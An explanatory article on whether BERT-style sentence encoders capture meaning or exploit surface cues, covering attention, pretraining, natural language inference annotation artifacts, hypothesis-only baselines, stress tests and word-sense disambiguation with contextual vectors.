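# Do BERT-style sentence encoders capture meaning or rely on surface heuristics, and how can tests tell?

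## What is a BERT-style sentence encoder, and what would count as capturing meaning?

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network that Google researchers released in October 2018. It is a transformer, the kind of network that also underlies today's chatbots, but it turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of writing text. Other programs use those vectors to classify a sentence, compare it with another or find it in a search. Any network that turns a sentence into vectors is a sentence encoder, and many are descended from BERT.

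When BERT came out, it set records on eleven language tasks, several of which seem to require some understanding of the sentences. But much simpler methods, such as counting the words two sentences share, can produce many of the same right answers, so the records don't by themselves show that BERT understands sentences. Determining whether it does requires some knowledge of how BERT produces its vectors, and a decision about what "meaning" should refer to.

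### One sentence on its way through BERT

BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 entries and splits rarer words into pieces that are in it. In an example from *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), "flightless" becomes *flight* and *less*, so the sentence *a penguin is a flightless bird* has seven pieces. A special classification marker goes before them and a separator after them.

Each piece then gets a vector of 768 numbers (1,024 in the larger of the two original models). This vector is the sum of one for the piece itself, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second sentence of the input. Without the position vector, a transformer would treat a sentence as a bag of words, and *dog bites man* would look the same as *man bites dog* (Abzianidze, Bylinina and Paperno, 2024, *Semantics and Deep Learning*).

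So far the numbers for *bird* owe nothing to the penguin. That changes in the layers, of which the smaller BERT has twelve, through a step called attention. Every position produces a query, a key and a value, all computed from its current vector. The match between one position's query and everyone's keys gives a set of weights that sum to 1, and the weighted average of the values is the update for that position:

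Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of the key vectors, and softmax turns the matches into weights. Abzianidze and colleagues work through a toy example, *the cat is sitting*, with three numbers per word. The vector for *is* starts as (−10, 5, 2). Its update comes 86 percent from *cat* and 14 percent from itself, and is roughly (2.3, 0.6, −3.6). Adding the update gives (−7.7, 5.6, −1.6), so the vector for *is* now contains some information about the cat. BERT runs twelve such operations in parallel in each layer, and a small network then adjusts each vector separately. The last layer produces one contextual word vector for every piece, and the one for *bird* depends on everything else in the sentence.

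What the vectors encode depends on training. Devlin and colleagues took about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, picked 15 percent of the word pieces at random, and trained BERT to predict the originals from the context on both sides. They replaced 80 percent of the chosen pieces with a mask symbol and 10 percent with a random word (*my dog is hairy* became *my dog is apple*), and left the rest unchanged. Since any visible word might be one it has to predict, the network has to keep a usable vector for every word. BERT was also trained to judge whether one stretch of text had followed another in the source, which it got right 97 to 98 percent of the time. RoBERTa, a 2019 successor, was trained without this second task.

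Nobody labelled any sentence with its meaning during training. Knowledge about penguins helps a model fill the gap after *a penguin is a flightless*, but so does the statistic that *flightless* and *bird* tend to occur together. The training objective rewards a correct prediction either way.

To use BERT on a particular task, engineers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples. A task with three labels adds only 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights to the network's 110 million. These new weights turn the final vector of the classification marker into a score for each label. Fine-tuning also adjusts all 110 million original weights, so a fine-tuned BERT is a somewhat different encoder from the pretrained one.

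### Two sentences together, or one at a time

Many of the tasks concern pairs of sentences, which can be handled in two ways. A cross-encoder takes both sentences as one input, with the separator between them, so attention can connect words across the two sentences. A classifier on top then gives a judgement about the pair. A bi-encoder processes each sentence separately and turns it into a single vector, its embedding. The two embeddings are compared afterwards.

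The main argument for the bi-encoder is speed. To find the closest pair among 10,000 sentences, a cross-encoder has to run 49,995,000 times, once for each pair. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) put this at about 65 hours on a graphics card of the day. A bi-encoder encodes each sentence only once, which took about five seconds for all 10,000.

Boiling down a sentence means pooling its word vectors. One can keep only the vector of the classification marker, average all the vectors, or take the largest value in each dimension; Sentence-BERT averages by default. The usual comparison is then cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings u and v:

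cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator divides out their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

Before fine-tuning, BERT's vectors are poor at measuring sentence similarity. Reimers and Gurevych compared cosine scores with human similarity ratings on seven datasets, using a rank correlation on which 100 is perfect agreement. Averaged BERT vectors scored 55, and the classification marker's vector scored 29. Averaged vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context, scored 61. BERT's vectors may still hold as much information as GloVe's, because BERT isn't pretrained to give similar sentences vectors that point in similar directions. Devlin and colleagues had also warned in a footnote that the marker's vector is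 not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning. The same network scored 75 after it was fine-tuned to compare sentences.

Evidence about one design does not necessarily apply to the other. A cross-encoder can compare two sentences word by word, which helps both with capturing meaning and with counting shared words. A bi-encoder has to compress each sentence separately before comparing them. When Reimers and Gurevych trained both designs to rate the similarity of arguments on two controversial topics and tested them on a third, the bi-encoder scored about 7 points lower.

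### From InferSent to the embedding models of 2026

Sentence encoders are older than BERT. Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, built InferSent, a recurrent network (one that processes words in sequence) trained on 570,000 labelled sentence pairs. They wanted a "universal" encoder, whose vectors would serve many other tasks unchanged. Among the seven architectures they compared, a network with an attention mechanism beat a simpler averaging one on the training task, 82.5 percent to 78.2, but lost to it on the other tasks, 82.1 to 83.1. They guessed that the stronger network had adapted too well to the dataset's biases. This is only a guess, and the second gap is small, but researchers have had the same concern about sentence encoders ever since.

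A year later, *Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018) presented two encoders. One is a transformer. The other averages vectors for words and neighbouring word pairs, then passes the result through a small network, so it retains little information about word order. On a standard similarity benchmark, the transformer's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.78 and the averaging version's at 0.72. The gap is modest given that the averaging version ignores most of the grammar, and it may be due to the benchmark as much as to the models.

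Sentence-BERT put BERT where InferSent had its recurrent network and kept most of the recipe. During training, a classifier receives u, v and their entry-by-entry difference |u − v|, and has to predict how the two sentences relate. Afterwards the classifier goes in the bin and cosine takes over, so the comparison in use is one that this training never directly optimised. Reimers and Gurevych also tried a version with triplets, made up of an anchor sentence a, a related sentence p and an unrelated one n, and this loss:

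max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + ε, 0)

This loss falls to zero once p is closer to a than n is by at least ε. Contrastive training extends the idea to many unrelated sentences at once, typically the others in the same training batch. Embedding models in use in 2026 commonly rely on some form of it. Some build on updated encoders such as ModernBERT (2024), and others on large generative models adapted to output a vector. Chatbots use such embedding models to look things up in a set of documents. Whoever assembles the training data decides what counts as a related pair. It might be two paraphrases, or a question and its answer, and "close" means something different in each case.

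### Natural language inference

InferSent and Sentence-BERT were trained on labels from natural language inference (NLI), and much of the evidence about shortcuts also comes from this task. A model must decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). The premise *Two women are embracing while holding to go packages* and the first hypothesis below are an example from Conneau and colleagues. The other two hypotheses are made up for illustration.

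| Hypothesis | Label | Lexical overlap with the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Two women are holding packages. | entailment | 5/9 = 0.56 |
| The women are sisters. | neutral | 2/11 = 0.18 |
| Nobody is holding anything. | contradiction | 1/12 = 0.08 |

The last column is the Jaccard measure, the number of distinct words the sentences share divided by the number of distinct words in both.

Entailment here is looser than in logic. A premise entails a hypothesis if a person reading the premise would typically take the hypothesis to be most likely true. Abzianidze and colleagues cite a pair whose premise says that someone was in Shapiro's office in Century City. The dataset counts this as entailing that Shapiro works in Century City, although people do keep offices in places where they don't work. A strictly logical system would be marked wrong on such items.

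### What "capturing meaning" can ask for

The phrase covers at least three demands, and an encoder may meet one and fail another.

The most modest requirement for capturing meaning is to represent the right sense of a word. In *I saw a crane pick up a steel beam*, an example from Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, the crane is a machine, not a bird, and a good contextual vector should reflect that. An encoder might also capture relations between words, such as that *couch* and *sofa* are synonyms, *hot* and *cold* are opposites, and a robin is a kind of bird.

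A more demanding criterion is compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a complex phrase is a function of the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Nefdt and Potts give this as the standard definition. A related idea is systematicity, which means that someone who understands *the kitten sleeps* and knows how puppies relate to kittens therefore understands *the puppy sleeps*. Nefdt and Potts also distinguish systems that compose meanings step by step from systems whose inputs and outputs only look as if they do. A memorised phrase such as *better late than never* can look composed when judged only by inputs and outputs, so good answers alone don't show whether a system composes meanings step by step.

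A model can meet one of these demands without meeting another. Pavlick (2021), in *Semantic Structure in Deep Learning*, reviews tests in which BERT had to complete *a robin is a …* and ranked *bird* above alternatives like *tree* every time. BERT also readily predicted *bird* for *a robin is not a …*. It captured that a robin is a kind of bird, but the *not* had little effect on its predictions.

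Researchers disagree about whether a network trained only on text can capture meaning at all. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are about things outside language, and argue that text alone cannot teach it. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable, learns to predict the messages between two islanders and starts impersonating one of them. It manages small talk but fails when the other islander, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon from sticks, because it has never connected words with things. They allow that a system trained further on labelled data, which specify semantic relations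 between texts, might learn some aspects of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that reference does not determine most meanings. A postage stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house and still be a stamp, because of its ties to payment, letters and delivery. Text contains many clues to such ties, and finding out whether a network has learned them requires examining how its internal states relate to each other.

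Tests of BERT and related models mostly avoid this dispute by using an operational standard. Abzianidze and colleagues replace the question of what a sentence's meaning is with the question of how to find out whether someone knows it. A person who knows what *a cat is sitting on a chair* means can pick out the situations where it is true and tell what follows from it. A text encoder can't take pictures as input, so the tests rely on inference and on comparisons between sentences. By this standard, an encoder captures meaning to the extent that its output changes when the meaning changes and stays steady when only the wording changes.

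### Heuristics, and where they can sit

The overlap column in the NLI table shows how the rule "many shared words, therefore entailment" gives the right answer for the entailed hypothesis without using what the sentences mean. The rule would also label *Two packages are holding women* as entailed, because its overlap is the same 0.56, but the premise doesn't entail it.

A heuristic, or shortcut, is a rule h that gives the same answers as the intended rule f on nearly all the training examples but different answers on some other inputs. The two rules also agree on nearly all test items drawn from the same source as the training data, so a high score on those items doesn't show which rule a model has learned. A test can separate the rules only with items on which their answers differ. Heuristics can also rely on cues other than overlap. Abzianidze and colleagues mention a model that learns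 to answer "contradiction" whenever the input contains the word *not*, which works as long as the contradictions in the dataset happen to be written that way.

If a system accepts the packages holding women, the mistake could come from the encoder's vectors, which may not encode who holds whom. Averaging fixed word vectors, for example, loses this information because both word orders give exactly the same average. According to *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019), InferSent's vectors can encode some abstract compositional structure, but whether they encode the right structure depends largely on the training data.

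Or the vectors may distinguish the two sentences, but the decision rule learned in fine-tuning does not use the difference because overlap was enough to fit the training set. Fine-tuning also changes the encoder, so the vectors themselves can come to reflect a bad rule.

The problem may also lie in the readout, the step that turns vectors into an answer. Two embeddings can differ sharply in a few of their 768 dimensions while their cosine similarity barely changes, because cosine sums over all the dimensions. A different comparison of the same vectors might recover the distinction without retraining the encoder.

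### The main views

Researchers who view the vectors favorably base their case on the information the vectors contain. Piantadosi and Hill argue that language models, including BERT, already have important parts of human-like meaning, though not all of it. After reviewing studies up to 2021, Pavlick also favors the view that the models capture word meanings, but reports a consensus that sentence encoders do not behave systematically in composition.

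Bender and Koller argue that the models exploit surface cues. They call the apparent reasoning "sometimes a mirage", citing two results from 2019. BERT scored well below chance on HANS, an NLI test set designed to make word overlap misleading. Its impressive score on a test of argument comprehension dropped to chance after researchers added negated copies of the items, so that certain words no longer predicted the answer.

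Pavlick thinks the encoder has the information but the task does not require it. In training, an encoder learns to turn text into representations and to turn representations into behaviour, and Pavlick attributes the failures at inference mainly to the second. This explanation would reconcile many results, but it relies heavily on probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a linguistic property from the hidden vectors. Pavlick concedes that probes are prone to false positives, since they may find distinctions that the model never uses.

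## Do high benchmark scores show that a model understands sentences?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. The most important benchmarks for sentence encoders have been two NLI datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. In 2018, strong systems scored between 70 and 80 percent on MultiNLI, and encoders in 2026 score around 90. The meaning of these scores depends a good deal on who wrote the questions and what instructions they were given.

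### Hypotheses written to order

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, the dataset later used to train InferSent. Its premises are photo captions. Paid online crowd workers read each caption and wrote three sentences to fit labels chosen in advance: one that is definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one that is definitely not true. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes MultiNLI, which was built by the same procedure and has 433,000 pairs drawn from ten genres of written and spoken English. MultiNLI has a "matched" test set from the genres in the training data and a "mismatched" one from other genres.

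For the premise *Two dogs are running through a field*, the SNLI guidelines gave the sample answers *There are animals outdoors* (entailment), *Some puppies are running to catch a stick* (neutral) and *The pets are sitting on a couch* (contradiction).

People who write such sentences all day develop routines, and in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found traces of these routines throughout the data. To write an entailed sentence, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as *guitar* with *instrument*, or left out the number and gender of the people. For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or an adjective that the caption doesn't mention. For a contradiction, they used *nobody* or *no*, or wrote that the people were sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. *Cat* became a sign of contradiction,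 probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Length also helps predict the label, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artifacts.

Across half a million items, the wording of the hypothesis predicts the label. This is a flaw in the dataset as a whole, but it doesn't make any single item wrong. For example, *The pets are sitting on a couch* does contradict the premise about the running dogs.

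### Guessing the label without the premise

Researchers can test how well the wording of a hypothesis predicts its label by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone. The label depends on the premise, so a classifier that never sees the premise should do no better than always choosing the most common label, which scores about 35 percent. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple program that counts words and neighbouring word pairs. It reached 67.0 percent on SNLI, and 53.9 and 52.3 percent on the two MultiNLI test sets.

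Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got similar figures (69 percent on SNLI and 55 percent on MultiNLI) from a version of InferSent that reads only the hypothesis. They also tested it on eight other datasets. On six of the ten, it did better than always guessing the most common label. The largest gains came on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people had written hypotheses to fit a given label. On SICK, where rules generated the sentence pairs and people only labelled them, there was no gain.

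Some gains of this kind don't come from artifacts. On a dataset about the roles that things play in events, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6 percent, while the best published system that read both sentences scored 80.6. Many hypotheses in the dataset are sentences like *Experts were sentient* or *The campaign was sentient*, whose labels a person could also guess without a premise. Poliak and colleagues accept that this is a sort of knowledge, though it isn't inference from one sentence to another.

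Gururangan and colleagues found the cue words with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ] = log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]

In Poliak and colleagues' counts for SNLI, for example, *sleeping* occurs 108 times, and 95 of those occurrences (88 percent) are in contradictions. A third of all hypotheses are contradictions, so an equally common word unrelated to the label would be expected to occur in contradictions 36 times. The PMI between *sleeping* and contradiction is therefore log₂(95/36) = 1.40 bits. *Nobody* occurs only in contradictions, so its PMI is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, the maximum when three labels are equally common.

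Raw PMI overrates rare words. *Opposing* occurs five times, always in entailments, so it also scores 1.58, although five cases could easily be luck. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the raw counts. Doing the same for every combination of word and label in this small sample lowers *sleeping* to 0.52 and *opposing* to 0.05, which is a more sensible order. Even the strongest cue words are fairly rare, so the 67 percent must come from combining many weak hints.

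Gururangan and colleagues then tested whether NLI systems that see the premise benefit from the same cues. They split each test set into "easy" items, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" items, which it had got wrong. DIIN, the best of the three systems they tested, scored 93.4 percent on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7 percent on the hard part. They concluded that the systems rely heavily on artifacts, which is plausible. But fastText scores zero on the hard items by construction, and a system that used only the same cues would score close to zero too, so DIIN was evidently using the premise in some way on most of them.

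### The argument test that BERT nearly passed

The argument comprehension result that Bender and Koller cite is the clearest case of a cue accounting for a BERT score. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a test in which a model gets a claim and a reason and has to pick the right warrant, the unstated assumption that connects the two. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is *Other search engines don't redirect to Google*, and the wrong one is *All other search engines redirect to Google*.

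BERT's best run out of twenty scored 77 percent, and its median run scored 71 percent. People without training on the task averaged 80 percent. Niven and Kao found BERT's scores suspiciously high because the items require knowledge about monopolies and search engines that BERT had not been given.

They looked for words that occur in only one of the two warrants. A word's coverage is the share of items in which it does so, and its productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant containing it is correct. *Not* had a coverage of 64 percent and a productivity of 61 percent, compared with the 50 percent productivity expected of a word that doesn't help predict the answer. On the test items alone, its productivity was only 52 percent, so this one word can't explain the score. But there were many others, including *is*, *do* and *cannot*.

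Niven and Kao got a more telling result when they trained BERT on the warrants alone, with no argument left to comprehend. Its best run still scored 71 percent. Adding back the reasons gained four points and adding back the claims gained two, and they add these gains to the 71 to account for BERT's full score of 77. That sum is somewhat imprecise because it combines the best runs of different experiments, but the 71 percent is still strong evidence that BERT can score well without comprehending the argument.

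They then balanced the cues by adding a copy of every item with the claim negated and the right and wrong warrants switched. In one copy, the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, and the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Because each warrant is now right once and wrong once, any rule based only on the warrants must score exactly 50 percent. BERT's best run scored 53 percent, and its median score was 50 percent.

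*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, already described adding such mirrored items to the training data. The accuracy of the models of the time fell to chance, and the paper took this as a sign that words and phrases alone could not solve the task. In hindsight, the mirrored items had probably removed the cues.

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That seems fair for the decision rule BERT learned from 1,210 training examples, but the experiment doesn't address whether its vectors held anything relevant to arguments.

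### Items that mislead a word-counter

Niven and Kao could mirror their dataset because every item had a built-in opposite. NLI pairs have none, so Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, selected items instead. They trained a simple statistical model that knows only which words occur in the premise, which occur in the hypothesis, and which pairs of words occur across the two. It has no access to word order. For an item x with correct label c*, they defined a lexically misleading score:

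LMS(x, c*) = the highest probability the word-only model gives to any label other than c*

They kept the items with a score of at least 0.7, on which the word-only model is confidently wrong. In one of them, the correct answer depends on recognizing that someone who is *not standing* may well be *sitting*, but the word *not* and the pair *standing*/*sitting* both suggest a contradiction. SNLI's development set had 999 such items.

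Seven systems from just before BERT scored between 85 and 89 percent on the full set and between 50 and 58 percent on the misleading items, where the commonest label alone gets 43. One of them, ESIM, compares the words of the two sentences after passing each through a recurrent network. Nie and colleagues retrained it on sentences whose words they had shuffled:

| | Full SNLI set | Misleading items |
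|---|---|---|
| ESIM, normal training | 88.2 | 55.3 |
| ESIM, trained on shuffled words | 86.8 | 45.5 |
| Human annotators | 88.3 | 80.8 |

In the first column, shuffling the training sentences barely lowers ESIM's accuracy, but in the second it leaves ESIM close to what always guessing the most common label would score. Part of the overall drop comes from how the items were selected, since items that fool a model are more likely to be mislabelled or debatable. Human accuracy also fell, by 7.5 points, compared with 33 for ESIM.

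Choosing items for their interesting grammar does not replace this kind of check. The word-only model correctly predicts that *We can't not go to sleep* entails *We have to go to sleep*, even though the pair seems to be a good test of double negation.

### Stress tests

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, started from mistakes. They sorted 100 errors by the best sentence encoder on MultiNLI and put 29 of them down to misleading word overlap and 13 to words such as *not*. Then they generated thousands of items for each of several suspected weaknesses. Here are InferSent's results, from a starting point of 70.3 percent on the ordinary matched set:

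| Stress test | How the items differ | InferSent's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | *I love the Cinderella story* / *I hate the Cinderella story* | 14.4 |
| Numbers | *350 pounds of cement* / *less than 750 pounds of cement* | 28.8 |
| Word overlap | *and true is true* added to the hypothesis | 50.0 |
| Negation | *and false is not true* added to the hypothesis | 46.8 |
| Length | *and true is true* added five times to the premise | 58.7 |
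| Spelling | one misspelt word, such as *teh* | 58.3 |

Accuracy on the antonym test was far below the 33 percent expected from random guessing. The premise and hypothesis in each pair differ by one word, and the six systems Naik and colleagues tested mostly answered "entailment". These systems evidently relied heavily on shared words, and later work examined whether BERT does too.

The negation result is harder to interpret. Naik and colleagues expected the extra *not* to cause more wrong "contradiction" answers. Those errors did not increase, but the systems wrongly answered "neutral" more often, probably because the added words reduced the share of words the two sentences had in common. A stress test can therefore reveal that a system is fragile even if the test is named after the wrong cause. Training on the added phrase didn't help much. A simple recurrent network retrained with *and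 false is not true* recovered to 69 percent on the negation test, then dropped to 49 percent when the added phrase was *green is not red*.

### A cue in the data need not be a cue in use

All of these results leave a gap in the argument against the models, because a hypothesis-only classifier's score shows only that the dataset contains a cue. A model that sees both sentences may or may not use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare a model to a person who learns a task from examples that allow cheating. The person has to cheat if half of each question is removed, but may still learn to do the task properly when given the whole question.

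One study tested whether RoBERTa relies on cues in the hypothesis. It took 300 SNLI items that a hypothesis-only or word-counting model had solved and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For the hypothesis *A little girl is riding her ox in a desert*, moving the girl in the premise from a lush green field to the Sahara turned a contradiction into an entailment. A model that follows the cues would keep giving the old label. RoBERTa gave the new label in about 73 percent of cases, compared with 16 percent for a word-counting model. But when a neutral item had become an entailment, RoBERTa was right only 42 percent of the time.

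*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) describes an earlier, cruder test, which deletes the premise at test time after normal training. BERT then scored 35.5 percent on MultiNLI, the same as always guessing the most common label. As Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, BERT never saw inputs without a premise in training, so the score may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than show that BERT normally uses the premise.

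Elazar and colleagues replaced each premise with one from a random other item. The two sentences are then unrelated, so the correct answer is almost always "neutral". They counted how often a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" changed its answer. On RTE, a smaller inference dataset, BERT did so nearly every time. On MultiNLI, the smaller BERT kept its original answer in 25 percent of cases and the larger one in 36 percent, even though the premise was gone. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset, passed the equivalent test in about 98 percent of cases or more, although that dataset is also full of cues. Whether a model uses a cue seems to depend on the dataset, so it has to be tested on each one.

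The same study contains perhaps the best single illustration of how little a benchmark score can reveal. Elazar and colleagues retrained T5-large, another transformer, with extra items that had random premises and the label "neutral". Its attentiveness rose from 71.5 to 99.7 percent, but its MultiNLI accuracy stayed at 89.3 percent.

### Whether to remove the cues

Cleaning up the datasets is harder than it sounds. Gururangan and colleagues note that deleting all the contradictions that contain *no* leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a cue for those labels. Deletion also removes useful examples, such as those that teach a model that a dog is an animal.

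Researchers disagree in principle about whether a single word should help predict the label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that for complex language tasks every correlation between a single simple feature and a label is spurious. On this view, the word *animal* alone should carry no information about the label, because the label always depends on the rest of the item. They also argue that realistic datasets will drift further from this ideal as they grow, because the people who write them have biases. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) counters that balancing too little leaves cues in the data, balancing too much discards meaningful signal, and balance may not even be a desirable goal. The stricter standard of Gardner and colleagues seems reasonable for a test set, because a test has to distinguish between possible explanations for a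 model's score. It is less clearly right for training data, where *nobody* is a useful hint about the label.

Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't solve the problem. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all models from 2023. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses scored 72 percent on those written by humans and 86 to 96 percent on those written by the models. GPT-4 used the phrase *swimming in a pool* more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 hypotheses.

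### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use MultiNLI because it is part of GLUE, a set of language tasks on which they routinely compare encoders. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), which introduced ModernBERT, acknowledges that many regard GLUE as saturated but still finds it informative for smaller encoders. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) reports that the smaller ModernBERT scores 89.1 percent on MultiNLI. *UltraBERT* (2026) lists 89.2 and 91.3 percent for two sizes of Ettin, a more recent encoder.

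Hypothesis-only scores have also risen, at least on MultiNLI. In *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025), T5-XXL, a much larger model than any from 2018, scored 64.2 percent on MultiNLI without the premise, about ten points more than fastText. On SNLI it scored 70.9 percent, barely more than the 2018 models. It scored about 52 percent on ANLI and WANLI, two newer datasets, so their hypotheses reveal less about the label but still contain some cues.

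The gap between easy and hard items hasn't closed either. Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't Learn, Ground* that a fine-tuned RoBERTa was still considerably less accurate on a sample of hard SNLI items than on easy ones. They also found that a simple measure of overlapping word sequences did better on the hard items, apparently because filtering out one cue had made another more useful.

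Large language models can do NLI without fine-tuning, from a prompt with a few examples. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models before any instruction training. With no examples, the models did poorly on most sets. With a few, the best reached 80 to 90 percent on several sets, but no more than 70 on ANLI. Much stronger models have come out since. A prompted model has had less opportunity than a fine-tuned one to learn the habits of SNLI's crowd workers. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, a prompted Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters scored 87 on the F1 measure (which combines precision and recall) with the premise and 24 without it. This gap is evidence that Gemma uses the premise. It is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that the dataset has no simple artifacts, because finding artifacts would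 require training a classifier on the hypotheses.

### What a score does license

A score of 90 percent on MultiNLI is good evidence that a model will get about 90 percent right on new sentence pairs that similar people write under similar instructions. That is enough for some applications.

Small differences between models are much less informative. In tests by Nie and colleagues, ESIM and a variant that follows the grammatical structure of the sentence scored almost the same on SNLI (88.2 and 88.1 percent), but the variant scored two points higher on the misleading items. Near the top of the scale, it is also unclear what the remaining errors are. Madaan and colleagues reviewed 40 MultiNLI items on which the largest Llama model's answers had been marked wrong, and found some room for interpretation in every one.

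A benchmark score supports a firmer conclusion when combined with a hypothesis-only score. If the best rule that ignores the premise gets about 64 percent of MultiNLI right, then a model that gets 91 percent right must give different answers from any such rule on at least 27 percent of the items. The premise must affect the model's answers on those items, but the effect could come from the meaning of the two sentences or from something as simple as the number of words they share.

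## Does BERT's vector for a word carry its meaning in context?

A model can get the right answer about a pair of whole sentences in many ways, so a single ambiguous word makes a simpler first test. The word *bank* has different meanings in *they walked along the bank of the river* and *she paid the cheque into the bank*. GloVe has only one vector for *bank*, which can't distinguish the two uses. BERT produces a different vector in each sentence, but that alone proves little, because any change in the surrounding words would change the vector. If BERT's vectors carry the word's meaning in context, the vector for *bank* in a sentence about a river should be closer to its vectors in other river sentences than to its vectors in sentences about banks that hold money.

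### Copying the label of the nearest neighbour

Nearest-neighbour sense disambiguation turns this idea into a score. It starts from sentences in which people have labelled the sense of each *bank*. BERT processes these sentences without any fine-tuning, and a program stores the vector of every *bank* together with its label. BERT then processes a new sentence, and the program compares the new vector with all the stored ones by cosine similarity and copies the label of the closest. In the formula from *Improved Word Sense Disambiguation Using Pre-Trained Contextualized Word Representations* (2019), h is the new vector and h′ stands for any stored vector from the same layer:

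h* = argmax cos(h, h′)

Suppose each vector had only two numbers. If the new *bank* is at (2, 4), a stored river bank at (1, 3) and a stored money bank at (4, 1), the new one's cosine similarity is 0.99 with the river bank and 0.65 with the money bank, so the method labels it as a river bank. The method has no training step of its own, so a right answer is due to BERT's vectors. Researchers can also look up the stored sentence that led to each wrong answer.

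Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019), in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, ran this test with the larger BERT on two standard datasets. The senses come from WordNet, a database of English word senses and the relations between them. Always choosing a word's most frequent sense is often a good guess, so that is the baseline to beat. These are the F1 scores:

| | Senseval-2 | Senseval-3 |
|---|---|---|
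| Most frequent sense | 54.8 | 59.0 |
| Flair vectors | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| ELMo vectors | 67.6 | 70.7 |
| Best earlier system | 66.9 | 73.4 |
| BERT vectors | 76.1 | 78.6 |

Flair and ELMo are recurrent networks whose word vectors also depend on context, so contextual vectors alone don't explain BERT's lead. When Wiedemann and colleagues plotted the vectors of *bank*, only BERT's formed clearly separate clusters for some senses.

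In one of their errors, the test sentence describes guns standing all along a river bank, and the closest stored sentence has a marine telling someone to get down behind a grass bank. WordNet lists these as different senses (sloping land and a long ridge), but the shared military setting evidently made their vectors similar. In another error, both sentences are about companies with a *land bank*, a stock of building land. The stored sentence had the label "financial institution", so the match was sensible and the label looks like the mistake.

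BERT's lead over the baseline shrank to 10 or 11 points on two further datasets, where the labelled sentences came from other kinds of text. On the harder one, BERT scored 59.8, compared with 48.4 for the most frequent sense and 71.4 for a system that fed BERT's vectors into a trained classifier. The vectors therefore probably held more information about senses than the nearest-neighbour readout extracted. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) describes a variant that compares a new vector with the average vector of each sense. It reports an F1 score of 71.1 with the smaller BERT, against a baseline of 64.8.

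These studies don't show how much of BERT's success comes from the topic of the sentence. A much simpler system could identify most river banks from words like *water* and *valley*. *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (2020) therefore compares BERT with a linear classifier built on fastText's fixed word vectors, to isolate the improvement from contextual vectors.

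### Same word, same meaning?

*WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) tests words in context without using sense labels. Each item in the Word-in-Context test has two short contexts that share a word, and the task is to decide whether the word means the same in both. For example, *air* has the same meaning in *air pollution* and *open a window and let in some air*, while *bed* has different meanings in a sentence about a river bed and one about sleeping. The meaning is the same in half the pairs, so guessing scores 50 percent, as does any model that gives a word one fixed vector. People scored 80 percent without a dictionary.

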